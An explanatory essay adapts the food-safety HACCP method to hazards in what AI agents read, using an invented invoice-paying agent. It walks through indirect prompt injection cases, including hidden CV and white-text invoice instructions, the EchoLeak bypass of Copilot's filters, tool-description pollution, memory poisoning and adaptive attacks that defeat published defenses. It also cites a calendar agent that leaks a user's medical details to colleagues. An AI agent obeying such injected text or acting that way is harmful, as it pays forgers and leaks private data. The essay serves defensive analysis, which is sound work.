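# Hazard analysis and critical control points for untrusted inputs to AI agents

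## The food-safety method, AI agents and untrusted inputs

Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, or HACCP (pronounced "hassip"), is a method for keeping food safe during production. The producer works out beforehand what could make the food dangerous, identifies the steps where control is essential, and monitors those steps closely instead of relying on tests of the finished product. The method grew out of the effort to feed astronauts in the early 1960s, and US law now requires most food manufacturers to use it or something very similar.

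An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing its next action. It may read web pages, documents, emails and the output of other software. Much of this is untrusted input, meaning text or data that someone other than the agent's user or operator could have written or altered. An attacker can sometimes use such input to make the agent send a file or pay a bill against its user's wishes. Food plants have long had a similar problem, because raw chicken often arrives contaminated with salmonella, and they manage it mainly through hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP).

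### Food for astronauts

*Happy 50th Birthday to HACCP* (Stier and Sperber, 2009) dates the method to 1959, when the food company Pillsbury joined the American space program as a contractor. Pillsbury worked with NASA and the US Army's laboratories in Natick, Massachusetts, which developed military rations. Food poisoning would have endangered both the astronaut and the mission, so Paul Lachance, the nutritionist who ran NASA's food work in Houston, allowed no salmonella or staphylococcus in the food and very few of the bacteria that indicate dirty handling.

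At first the team relied on tests. Lachance (2006), in *Oral History Transcript*, recalled that if a finished product tested positive, the makers threw out the whole batch and started again. Stier and Sperber write that testing enough food to be sure of the rest left little to eat. NASA bought top-quality ingredients, but the spices still came in full of pathogens, so the team had to make the food safe after it arrived.

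The method came from engineering. From 1963 the Apollo program office sent its contractors a series of reliability guidelines, which drew on a military technique called failure mode and effects analysis. Engineers using it go through a system part by part, ask how each part could fail, and trace what would follow. The guidelines mainly concerned spacecraft hardware, but food also counted as mission-critical, according to NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone*. Contractors therefore had to draw a blueprint of how they made a pudding or a spaghetti bar, from the standards for buying ingredients onward. The team could then mark the steps that needed a check. One problem with chicken stew was the seal on the pouch. Food caught in the seam could make it give way later and let contamination in, and Lachance put the reject rate at that step at 10 to 15 percent.

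It is unclear who first used the term "critical control point". Lachance credited NASA but admitted that the 1963 document does not contain the exact phrase. Stier and Sperber trace the practice further back, to munitions makers who wanted reliable shells.

The first version of HACCP had three principles: analyze the hazards, determine the critical control points, and monitor them. Pillsbury applied the method to its own products after glass got into its farina, a cereal fed to infants, and presented it publicly in 1971. That summer two people died of botulism from canned soup. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked Pillsbury to train its inspectors, and rules for canned food followed in 1973. Pillsbury added critical limits and corrective actions based on its own experience. In 1992 two expert committees, one American and one from the international food-standards body Codex Alimentarius,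 added verification and documentation, and in 1997 they made their texts consistent. After an *E. coli* outbreak in 1993, the meat and poultry industries themselves lobbied for regulation to win back customers. Within a decade the Department of Agriculture required HACCP for meat and poultry, and the FDA required it for seafood and juice.

The seven principles appear in NACMCF's *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997), the text of the American committee (in full, the National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods). In plain words they run:

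1. Conduct a hazard analysis: list whatever is reasonably likely to cause illness or injury if nobody controls it.
2. Determine the critical control points, the steps where control is essential to prevent or eliminate a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level.
3. Establish critical limits, the measurable values that separate safe from unsafe operation at each of those steps.
4. Establish monitoring: plan who measures what, and how often, to see whether each step is under control.
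5. Establish corrective actions, so that staff know what to do when a measurement breaks a limit.
6. Establish verification: check by other means that the plan is sound and that people are following it.
7. Keep records of the plan and of everything done under it.

Lachance told a story that shows what the later principles are for. Workers at a New Jersey cannery shut off the retorts, the pressure cookers that sterilize canned food, a few minutes early so they would have enough light to hunt deer. The company sold the soup, several people came down with botulism, and he thought a couple of them had died. Canners already knew how much time, heat and pressure the soup needed, so the plant had its critical control point and its critical limit, but no one noticed the violation and held the batch back.

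HACCP also depends on what NACMCF calls prerequisite programs, meaning general good practice such as sanitation and equipment maintenance. Stier and Sperber blame most food-safety failures since HACCP spread on lapses in these programs, not on the method itself. Sperber did Pillsbury's first hazard analyses for consumer products, so he has reason to defend the method, but their conclusion is still a reason not to expect a few control points to make up for a dirty plant. Before a team applies the first principle, it has to draw a flow diagram of the process and check it against the actual operation. For an agent, this means finding out what text goes in, at which step, and what the model does with it.

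### How an agent reads

A language model takes text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. It adds that token to the text and predicts again. To make an agent, developers connect the model to software and give the model descriptions of tools, such as a web search, a mailbox or a payment system. When the model writes a tool call, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the end of the text. The model continues from there, sometimes making more calls, until it finishes the task.

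Retrieval adds more text to the model's input by searching a database or a set of files for passages relevant to the task. Memory adds notes from earlier sessions. Six cyber-security agencies from five countries, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), warn that each of these components gives attackers another way in. When the model chooses an action, it works from a single stream of text containing the operator's instructions, the user's request, a stranger's email and last week's notes, one after another.

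Older software can keep instructions separate from data. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into, say, the name field of a web form, and the database runs it. Parameterized queries prevent this. The programmer fixes the command in advance and passes the user's text separately, so the database engine cannot interpret that text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that language models have no place for such a barrier, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can mark untrusted text as data and train a model to give its operator's instructions priority. These measures make attacks harder, but they impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not contain.

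### Indirect prompt injection

An attacker can exploit this through indirect prompt injection, by planting instructions in content that an agent will read while doing its user's task and hoping the agent will follow them. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has hidden a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. The model may treat that line as an instruction, even though the recruiter supplied the CV as data.

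Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, but people had generally assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that when an application retrieves text from elsewhere, an attacker can influence it without using it directly. The attacker can put instructions on a web page, or email them to someone whose assistant reads the inbox. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, on code-completion engines, and on test applications of their own. Web page text that was invisible to human visitors still affected the model when it read the page from the browser's sidebar.

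Greshake and colleagues also described ways to make the attack harder to detect or remove. A short injection can contain an instruction to fetch a longer one from another address. An injection that is copied into memory can persist into later sessions, and one that reaches an assistant able to send email could spread from inbox to inbox like a computer worm. They compare processing untrusted text to running a stranger's program. Their demonstrations, on systems from early 2023, show that such attacks can work, but not how often they work against current models with current defenses.

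Official advice has since focused on managing prompt injection rather than eliminating it. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection in the way that parameterized queries fixed SQL injection, and that developers should aim to make attacks less likely and less damaging. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. His argument is based on how the models work, so a better filter or a better-trained model would not by itself refute it, though either might reduce the remaining risk considerably. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies similarly said that strong controls on inputs can "partially mitigate" many common risks, and that organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That August, Mascellino (2026) reported in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls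 for Agentic AI Systems* that the NCSC was urging sandboxing (which confines an agent to a closed-off environment), oversight and tight access controls.

### An agent that pays invoices

An invented agent that handles a company's invoices will serve as the example from here on. Its flow diagram has seven steps.

| Step | What happens | Who could have shaped the text |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | The agent receives a supplier's email and attachment | Anyone who can send mail to that address |
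| S2 | Software extracts the text of the attachment | The sender, including through text that a human reader would not see |
| S3 | The agent retrieves the supplier's record and the company's payment policy | Company staff, suppliers who gave their own details, and earlier runs of the agent |
| S4 | The agent looks up the supplier on the web | Anyone who can publish a page |
| S5 | The model chooses an action | Everyone above, since all of it now sits in one stream |
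| S6 | A tool schedules a payment, sends an email or changes the supplier's record | The model, through its choice at S5 |
| S7 | A summary goes into memory | The model, for later runs to read |

Suppose a forger sends an invoice with a line of white text on a white background, saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the agent must update the record before paying. A clerk who opens the file sees an ordinary invoice. At S2 the software discards the color, so the hidden line looks like all the others. At S5 it is in the same stream as the payment policy. If the model obeys it, the agent writes the forger's account number into the company's database at S6 and notes at S7 that the bank details are up to date. Even if the real supplier's next invoice is clean, the agent will still retrieve the forger's account number at S3, now from a source that everyone in the company trusts. Unlike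 a simple production line, where the finished product leaves the building, the agent takes some of its own output back in as raw material.

The six agencies describe a similar hypothetical case. An organization gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and through it can alter contracts and approve payments. No alarm goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate, because a trusted agent carried out every action.

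Web searches turned up no published work that applies HACCP by name to the inputs of AI agents, so the agent's side of every comparison below is new rather than established practice. The agencies recommend a different method, System Theoretic Process Analysis, which is used to find dangerous interactions among the parts of a system. They consider the analysis of single components insufficient for agents, and the same criticism can be made of HACCP, which examines a process step by step. For example, the false bank details do their damage through a loop from S6 back to S3, which a step-by-step review could easily miss. The agencies also advise security controls at every point where information enters or leaves the system. A HACCP analysis would identify which few of those points are essential and what measurement would show that one of them had failed. That might be more useful to a company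 with an invoice agent and a limited budget.

HACCP may not give the people who build and run AI agents a workable way to check what their agents read and act on. That depends on whether they can find real control points in the agents and set measurable limits there. Stier and Sperber recall that HACCP's success in factories led the public and regulators to expect raw meat and fresh produce without pathogens. The method could not deliver that, because farms and kitchens have no step as definitive as the pasteurization of milk. If agents have no such step either, a HACCP plan for them could turn out to be mostly general good practice with added paperwork.

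## What counts as a hazard in retrieved data and tool outputs

Identifying control points in the invoice agent first requires a list of what could go wrong with the text it reads. In food safety, NACMCF's definition of a hazard covers anything biological, chemical or physical that, without controls, is reasonably likely to make people ill or injure them. The definition covers only safety, so the plan leaves out quality problems such as a stale burger. It also assumes no controls are in place, so a plant cannot drop salmonella from its list just because it cooks the meat.

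For an agent, a hazard would be a property of an input that is reasonably likely to cause a harmful action if nobody controls it. If an agent handling an invoice pays a stranger, that is a safety problem, whereas a clumsy summary of the invoice is a quality problem.

### From the flow diagram to the list

A HACCP team completes five tasks before it lists any hazards. First, it brings together people from fields such as engineering, sanitation and microbiology, including some who work on the line. Second, it describes the food and how it will be distributed. Third, it identifies who will eat the food, since infants and sick people are easier to harm. Fourth, it draws a flow diagram of every step under the plant's control. Fifth, it walks through the plant to check the diagram.

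An agent's design documents show what its developers meant to connect, which may differ from what the model receives. The equivalent of the walk would be to send test invoices through the live agent and record the exact text that reaches the model at each call. The team should also look for connections missing from the design documents.

Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, overlooked a connection of this sort. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company had set up a model to sort the problem reports that users file on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and the model could run commands, so an attacker could put instructions in a report's title. The sorting job could not change Cline's source code, but it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the nightly job that published new versions. An attacker could plant files there for the publishing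 job to load, and so gain access to that job's credentials. GitHub opens the cache to every job in a repository, even one that makes no explicit use of it, so a diagram based on the sorting job's own settings would have left this path out. On February 17, 2026, someone used an exposed credential to publish an altered version of Cline's software, which stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The alteration only installed another, legitimate program.

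Once the diagram has been checked, the team can start the hazard analysis. It first brainstorms, going through the ingredients, equipment and activities at each step and listing everything that might enter the food, grow in it or survive. It then judges how severe and how likely each hazard would be, and keeps those that are reasonably likely to hurt someone.

NACMCF's examples show how the two judgments work together. In raw beef for frozen patties, the committee rates *E. coli* O157:H7 as very unlikely but keeps it in the plan, along with the more common salmonella, because these bacteria can kill children and old people. In precooked chicken, workers may contaminate the meat with *Staphylococcus aureus* while boning it, but the bacterium has to multiply to about a million per gram before its toxin can make anyone ill. Careful handling and rapid freezing prevent that, so the committee leaves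 *S. aureus* out of the plan. That decision depends on the handling and freezing, so a plant with slower freezers might have to decide differently.

The plan won't protect against a hazard missed at this stage, however well staff follow the plan, because each control point and critical limit is designed for a particular hazard on the list. For example, if the list omits glass, cooking the food at exactly the right temperature will still leave any glass in it.

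### What can be wrong with an input

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 prompt injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page for every 100,000 addresses. About 70 percent of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser does not display, such as comments and metadata. The team also ran 5,200 trials on 13 models. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8 percent of the time when they received a page as plain text, and less often when the input preserved the page's structure. This suggests a higher risk in S2, where the invoice agent's software reduces an attachment to plain text.

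Many of these injections were not attempts at theft, but came from site owners who wanted to protect their content, detect bots or improve their reputation. Google ran a similar scan and got false alarms, because articles about prompt injection tend to contain examples of it. After Google filtered these out, SecurityWeek reported, it was left with pranks, search-engine tricks, helpful guidance and some malicious attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) described sites that hid text to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. These findings help estimate the likelihood of an injection at S4, where the agent searches the web. They help much less at S1, because a forger who emails this company has chosen it as a target.

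An input can be dangerous without containing any instruction. For example, a forged invoice might list the wrong account number under the real supplier's name, and the agent would pay it as its operator had instructed. Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not prevent this, because the account number is data. The company would have to check the account number against a source the forger could not have written, such as by calling the supplier on a phone number it already had.

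Conversely, that check does nothing against a hidden line that tells the agent to email last year's contracts to an outside address, because the line makes no claim that anyone could verify. To control this hazard, the company has to stop the model from obeying the text or block the email. The white-text forgery from the previous section combined both hazards, a false account number and an order to save it. A company that controlled only the order would still be vulnerable to a forgery that contained just the false number.

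Tools also bring in text through their descriptions, which their makers write and which models largely rely on to choose a tool. In *Les Dissonances*, presented in February 2026, Li, Cui and colleagues showed how a malicious tool can use its description to get agents to call it. One popular tool for searching YouTube takes a comma-separated list as input. The researchers wrote another tool whose description offered to prepare that list, and agents called it just before the search. The new tool did prepare the list, but when the user asked about a certain political candidate, it changed the search to look for a scandal about him. The search tool then returned real videos for the altered search.

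Li and colleagues call this polluting. They also describe harvesting, in which the malicious tool collects information that other tools have produced, such as a user's address or medical searches. They tested 66 real tools from two widely used collections and found that a malicious tool could insert itself before or after at least 75 percent of them. Of these, 72 percent were vulnerable to harvesting and 68 percent to polluting. The tests started with the malicious tool already available to the agent, so the figures measure how much harm such a tool could do, not how often one gets in. Li and colleagues argue that one could get in easily, because developers import tools in bundles and some sites publish tools without review. Reviewing a tool at installation might not be enough, because the tool can load its description from its maker's server and change it later.

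Contaminated memory, like the invoice agent's note at S7 about the forged bank details, is hard to trace because later runs will read it as the agent's own finding. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four kinds of attack that research teams published within about ten days in July. In another of the four, Manifold Security showed that an input can pass for the user's own. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome waited for a click before running certain built-in tasks but did not check that the click was real, so another browser extension could forge one in six lines of code.

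Some hazards don't involve an attacker. A German supplier may write 1,250 as 1.250, and software that reads this as one and a quarter will underpay. The payment policy at S3 may be last year's. A payment tool may time out after the money has been sent, so the agent sees an error and pays again. An analysis limited to attacks would miss these hazards, though they may well be the most frequent problems in an accounts department.

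### EchoLeak, step by step

In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's confidential data. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files, so an outsider who could not question it directly could still feed it text by emailing an employee. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, is better known as EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the chain of safeguards the attack had to get past.

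Microsoft screened incoming text with a classifier trained to spot injected instructions, but the attacker worded an email as a request to its human reader, and the classifier let it through. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, the retrieval system gave the model the email along with internal files. The model followed the email's instructions and wrote confidential data into a web address in its answer. A filter removed links written in the usual format but missed a variant that gives the address separately, below the text. The attacker had also made the link an image, so the chat window tried to load it without a click. A browser rule blocked images from unapproved sites, but one approved site was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it, and it fetched the attacker's address with the data inside.

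Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May 2025 and knew of no customers attacked this way. It rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the score in the US government's vulnerability database was 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

A HACCP team would probably have marked the retrieval step as the place where contamination entered. Reddy and Gujral similarly argue that Copilot should never have mixed outside email with internal documents in one prompt. The hazards at the end of the chain would have been harder to spot, because the chat window loaded images and the Teams service fetched web page previews as they normally do. A team that checked how each part could fail might have passed both.

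In ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, the request that carried the stolen data left from the AI service's own servers, so the user's company might have seen nothing in its monitoring. NACMCF asks for a diagram of the steps under the plant's direct control and makes the rest optional. For an agent that runs on another company's servers, a diagram limited to the steps the user's company controls can omit the step where data leaves.

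### Unsafe interactions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method that the six cyber-security agencies recommend, is meant for cases in which nothing has broken. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, points out that software, unlike a valve, does not wear out. It usually causes losses by doing what its developers intended in circumstances where that is unsafe. She defines a hazard as a state of the whole system in which a loss can occur, such as a runaway reaction in a chemical plant, whereas in HACCP a hazard is something in the food.

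*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) sets out the method's four steps, which would apply to the invoice agent roughly as follows. The analysts first identify the losses, one of which is that the company pays someone it does not owe. They then diagram who controls what and what feedback returns. The agent controls the supplier's record and reads it back later, but the real supplier has no way to correct it. The diagram also shows the loop from S6 back to S3. Next, the analysts look for actions that would be unsafe in some context, such as changing bank details on the authority of the same message that asks for payment. Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could happen.

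STPA can also find harm where every input is accurate. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. When its user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting, the agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues to explain why. A search for contaminated inputs would miss this harm because there is no attacker and no false data.

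Doshi and colleagues started with the people affected and what they value, and treated the violation of each value as a possible loss. They derived rules from these losses that were precise enough for software to enforce, such as a rule that no email may contain details private to someone other than the recipient. They wrote a formal model of the agent's tools and had a program search it for sequences of steps that broke the rules. The program quickly found leaks when the rules weren't enforced. Enforcing them eliminated the leaks it could find and still allowed safe sequences. The search covered only sequences of limited length in a model, not a running agent, and the result depends on someone correctly labeling the private data.

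The evidence for STPA on agents is therefore still thin. Rismani and colleagues tried it on a system that predicts infections in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump and image generators, none of which was an agent that uses tools. They found that the main steps carried over with some adaptation. The work was also slow. For the insulin pump, the lead author met the researchers monthly for eight months. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) treats cost, rather than doubt about its value, as the main obstacle to wider use of STPA.

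Food scientists have also begun to look beyond HACCP. In *The application of systematic accident analysis tools to investigate food safety incidents*, Díaz De Oleo, Manning and colleagues (2024) note that outbreaks continue at companies with validated and audited systems, which raises doubts about relying on HACCP alone. They recommend systematic accident analysis tools, including the accident model behind STPA, but warn that these take as much time and skill as HACCP.

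A company with one invoice agent is unlikely to pay for eight months of meetings. It could still ask STPA's most useful question, which is when each action the agent can take at S6 would be unsafe even if every input were clean. The answers would add a few rows to a HACCP list and probably catch a leak like the one from the calendar.

### An agent that picks its next step

Another weakness of HACCP here is that its flow diagram assumes a fixed order of steps. A beef patty always goes through the oven before the freezer. The invoice agent's first two steps are also fixed, but from S3 onward the model chooses which tools to call and when. It might skip the policy, search the web twice, or pay before looking up the supplier. An agent with five tools that makes ten calls has 5¹⁰ possible routes, or nearly ten million, which is too many for any team to review one at a time.

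The team can instead review what may flow from one tool into another. Five tools give only 25 ordered pairs, counting each tool paired with itself, and many are harmless. A flow from a web page to a payment deserves attention wherever it occurs in the run. Similarly, the rule about private details in emails applies to any route that ends in an email. Reviewing pairs will miss some hazards, because some harm takes three steps, as in Cline's case.

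A HACCP plan only works if someone can list the agent's tools and say what the agent is for. Doshi and colleagues concentrate on agents built for one task because they find it hard to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent, and the same limit applies here. A plan could suit an agent that handles invoices, and the team would redo the hazard analysis whenever somebody added a tool. For an assistant that can install new tools and browse anywhere, the plan's flow diagram would be out of date before the team had checked it.

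### Hazards for the invoice agent

Ratings of likelihood for an agent are less certain than they appear. Conventional risk analysis multiplies the yearly frequency of each possible bad event by its cost, then adds up the results. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, argue that this is impractical for systems built on language models, because nobody can list all the events and attackers change their methods in response to defenses. NACMCF accepts expert opinion where data are lacking, and it asks teams to write down their reasons so that others can revisit them.

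The ratings below are judgments of that kind. They assume that the agent can pay without a person's approval, that the company wrote all the agent's tools, and that no specific control is in place yet. "High" severity means that money or private data leaves the company and may not be recoverable. "Medium" means that staff can usually fix the problem.

| Step | Hazard | Source | Severity | Likelihood | Reason and decision |
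|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Instruction in an email or attachment | Anyone who can send mail | High | Medium | An attempt costs almost nothing. Keep. |
| S1 | False account number in plain view | A forger posing as a supplier | High | High | It does not need to trick the model and could fool a clerk too. Keep. |
| S2 | Invisible text that becomes ordinary text | The sender | High | Medium | A person checking the original file would not see it. Keep. |
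| S2 | Misread amount or date | Extraction software and varied formats | Medium | High | It needs no attacker. Keep. |
| S3 | False bank details in the supplier's record | A forger, through an earlier run | High | Low, until one forgery succeeds | Every later payment relies on the record. Keep. |
| S3 | Outdated payment policy | Company staff | Medium | Medium | Policies change, and old copies remain in the files. Keep. |
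| S4 | Instruction or false claim on a web page | Anyone who can publish a page | High | Low | Injections are rare on the open web, but a forger can build a site for his invented supplier. Keep, because of the severity. |
| S4 | Malicious tool description or polluted result | A tool's maker | High | Very low | The company wrote its own tools. Leave out, and reconsider when anyone adds an outside tool. |
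| S5 | One supplier's private terms in the stream while the model writes to another | The company's own accurate records | High | Medium | Every input is clean, so only a review of the agent's actions would find it. Keep. |
| S6 | Error message after a payment that went through | The payment tool | Medium | Medium | The agent may pay twice. Keep. |
| S7 | Note recording a false detail as verified | The model, repeating earlier text | High | Medium | Later runs would read it without knowing where it came from. Keep. |

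## Accidental contamination and deliberate attack

Most of the severe hazards on the invoice agent's list come from people who can change their methods once they learn how the company checks its inputs. Bacteria can't do this, and HACCP relies heavily on evidence collected in advance. For example, a beef plant heats its patties to a temperature that studies have shown kills the bacteria, and monitors that temperature. Those studies are part of the plan's validation, the evidence that the plan would control the hazards if staff followed it.

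The most serious objection to using HACCP for agents is that this evidence goes out of date as soon as an attacker responds to it:

1. A validated limit protects people only if the hazard responds to the control tomorrow as it did in the study.
2. An attacker can choose the input after learning about the control.
3. Therefore, a limit validated on yesterday's attacks does not show that an agent is safe from tomorrow's.

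### Bacteria that adapt

Even in food, a hazard's response to a control can change. Many meat plants use disinfectants such as benzalkonium chloride. In *Gene emrC Associated with Resistance to Quaternary Ammonium Compounds*, Kawacka and Olejnik-Schmidt (2024) tested this disinfectant on 153 samples of *Listeria monocytogenes*, a bacterium that causes an often fatal illness, from the Polish meat industry. Just over half showed reduced sensitivity, and these tended to carry resistance genes. Of 51 samples from bacon, collected over 13 months, 48 carried the most common of these genes, so a resistant strain may have become established.

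This resistance may not matter much if a plant uses enough disinfectant. *Nonsynonymous Mutations in fepR Are Associated with Adaptation of Listeria monocytogenes* found that mutations in a different gene helped *Listeria* adapt to low concentrations, but not survive the concentrations recommended for food plants. Heat resistance is more worrying. Li and Gänzle (2016), in *Some Like It Hot*, question whether cooking beef patties to the recommended internal temperature of 71°C kills certain very heat-resistant *E. coli* found in beef. Guragain, Smith and Bosilevac (2024), in *Methods for Screening and Isolating Extremely Heat-Resistant Escherichia coli from Meat Sources*, attribute such resistance mainly to a stretch of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another.

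These changes usually take time. *Evaluation of a Newly Developed Vacuum Dried Microtiter Plate* cites a comparison from two Melbourne hospitals, where *Enterococcus* bacteria collected after 2010 were ten times more tolerant of rubbing alcohol than earlier ones. Some bacteria happened to tolerate the alcohol better, and more of those survived. A food plant can therefore rely on a validated limit for some time, particularly if it leaves a safety margin and watches for new strains. An attacker, by contrast, can try hundreds of variations in a day and deliberately build on the ones that come closest to working.

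### What adaptive attacks did to published defenses

An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defense it faces. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used such attacks on 12 published defenses. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model misbehave. The developers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90 percent against most of the 12.

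One developer trained a model to resist injected instructions and reported that 2 percent of a standard set of attacks succeeded. Adaptive attacks, however, succeeded 96 percent of the time. Of four filters that screen text for injections, three let through more than 90 percent of attacks and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71 percent. Combining several filters did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 human participants. The participants collectively succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated search succeeded in 69 percent of them.

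These tests were deliberately hard on the defenses. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defense. When they tested the filters, their search also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a company would normally keep private. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defenses by these rates because the test conditions varied.

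*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses against a weaker attacker, which did not know which defense it faced, learned only whether each attack had worked, and had six rounds to improve. On an agent running the older model GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard had stopped every attack in a fixed set, but the adaptive attacks succeeded 28 percent of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, which resists injections better, the rate rose from zero to only 4.6 percent. A weaker attacker does less damage, but in both cases the zero success rate for fixed attacks was misleading.

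A forger could get the same kind of feedback from the invoice agent by checking which of his invoices were paid. His failed attempts might alert the company, which is a good reason to monitor them. But he could also practice elsewhere, since some of the filters that Ma and colleagues tested, such as PromptGuard, are free to download. The company might then see only the finished attack.

The newest results are from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had a group of AI agents attack models in 100 invented scenarios, with up to 320 tries at each. The aim was to make the model use a tool unrelated to its task. The action was usually harmless, so a model could not pass just by refusing to do harm. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defenses that Google places around its models, so the results are for the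 models alone.

Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant model tested. When three older Gemini models took turns as the attacker, with 150 tries per scenario, it resisted attack in every scenario. When the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon itself, it resisted in 87 percent of scenarios, and in 66 percent when the attacker could use all 320 tries. The defending model was the same throughout. The release of a better AI model can therefore make attacks on an existing agent more effective, as if the bacteria in a food plant had become more heat-resistant.

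*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which people successfully attacked all 13 leading models, although at most 8.5 percent of attempts succeeded against any one model.

The objection to HACCP is therefore largely right about filters and trained models. As Nasr and colleagues point out, a test can never prove that such a defense is robust. Failing to break it means little unless the testers tried hard. A filter that has passed a weak test may still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues expect filters to stop some unsophisticated attacks, and many of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the open web were not aimed at anyone in particular. Those injections are closer to ordinary contamination, so a filter's results on last month's examples are probably a useful guide to how it will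 do on next month's.

### Controls that do not depend on the wording

An attacker's freedom to choose the text matters less if the control does not depend on the text's content. For example, if the payment tool pays only into accounts that a member of staff has approved, a forger cannot get money sent to an unapproved account by rewording the invoice.

The results from Ma and colleagues support this distinction. Adaptation did not help the attacker against Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use, although 7.7 percent of attacks on GPT-4o-mini still succeeded. CaMeL and ROPE track where information came from and limit what it can affect. Ma and colleagues argue that rewording an injection cannot defeat these two defenses as long as their rules are set correctly, but several of them helped develop ROPE and so have a stake in that claim. DRIFT also restricts the agent's actions,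 but it relies partly on a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. Adaptation more than doubled the attack success rate against DRIFT, from 2.6 to 6.4 percent on GPT-4o-mini.

These controls can make an agent less useful. On four of the five models, CaMeL caused the largest drop in the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed. DRIFT lowered that share by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5, while Progent and ROPE lowered it by at most 7.

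Invoices are also an awkward case, because the user asks for a payment but leaves the amount and the payee to the document. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user had specified. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, 17 percent of attacks succeeded when the user gave every detail, and 54 percent when the user left the choice of action to the document. Paying an invoice falls between these two levels of specification.

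The company could take the account number from the supplier's record instead of the invoice. But the agent can change that record at S6, so a forger who cannot get past the payment rule will try to change the record or fool the person who approves accounts. The company would have to protect both the record and the approval step. A control that ignores wording can still fail, but the company knows what must be secure for it to work.

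### Food defense

The food industry has also faced deliberate attacks. In December 2013, a contract worker at a Japanese frozen-food company put the pesticide malathion into several products. At least 2,843 people had mild illnesses, and the company recalled 6.4 million packages. Most HACCP plans would not have prevented this, because they address accidental contamination.

In the United States, the main response is the FDA's *Mitigation Strategies to Protect Food Against Intentional Adulteration* (2016), often known as the Intentional Adulteration rule. When the FDA proposed a system modeled on HACCP, some commenters objected that food safety deals with known risks, while attackers keep changing their methods. The FDA replied that the overall approach still worked. A company has to identify where it is vulnerable, take measures there, and make sure they stay in place.

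However, the FDA dropped the requirement for validation. Most measures against an attacker make it harder to reach the food or to contaminate it unnoticed, and the agency accepted that companies usually cannot validate such measures scientifically. A laboratory can measure how many bacteria survive at 71°C, but there is no comparable test for how many attackers a locked hatch would stop.

The rule covers American and foreign facilities that must register with the FDA, unless the business averages less than $10 million a year in sales. It also exempts repacking that leaves the food's own container intact, and most storage other than liquids in tanks. It addresses only attacks meant to cause widespread harm to public health, so an attack by a worker with a grudge against one customer is outside its main purpose.

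Each facility must carry out a vulnerability assessment that considers, at each step in the process, how much harm a contaminant could do, how easily someone could reach the food, and whether an attacker could succeed in contaminating it. In draft guidance, the FDA shows how to estimate the harm by counting servings. Suppose a dry ingredient passes an open point at 1,000 pounds a minute, and someone could stand there unnoticed for two minutes. That puts 2,000 pounds at risk, or 8,000 four-ounce servings, which scores 8 out of 10.

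The assessment must allow for an inside attacker. The FDA tells companies to assume that this person is allowed into the plant, has a basic understanding of how it works, and can obtain a deadly contaminant that isn't visible in the food and can survive processing. This is a large departure from HACCP, where the most important control may be cooking or pasteurization, which would not destroy such a contaminant.

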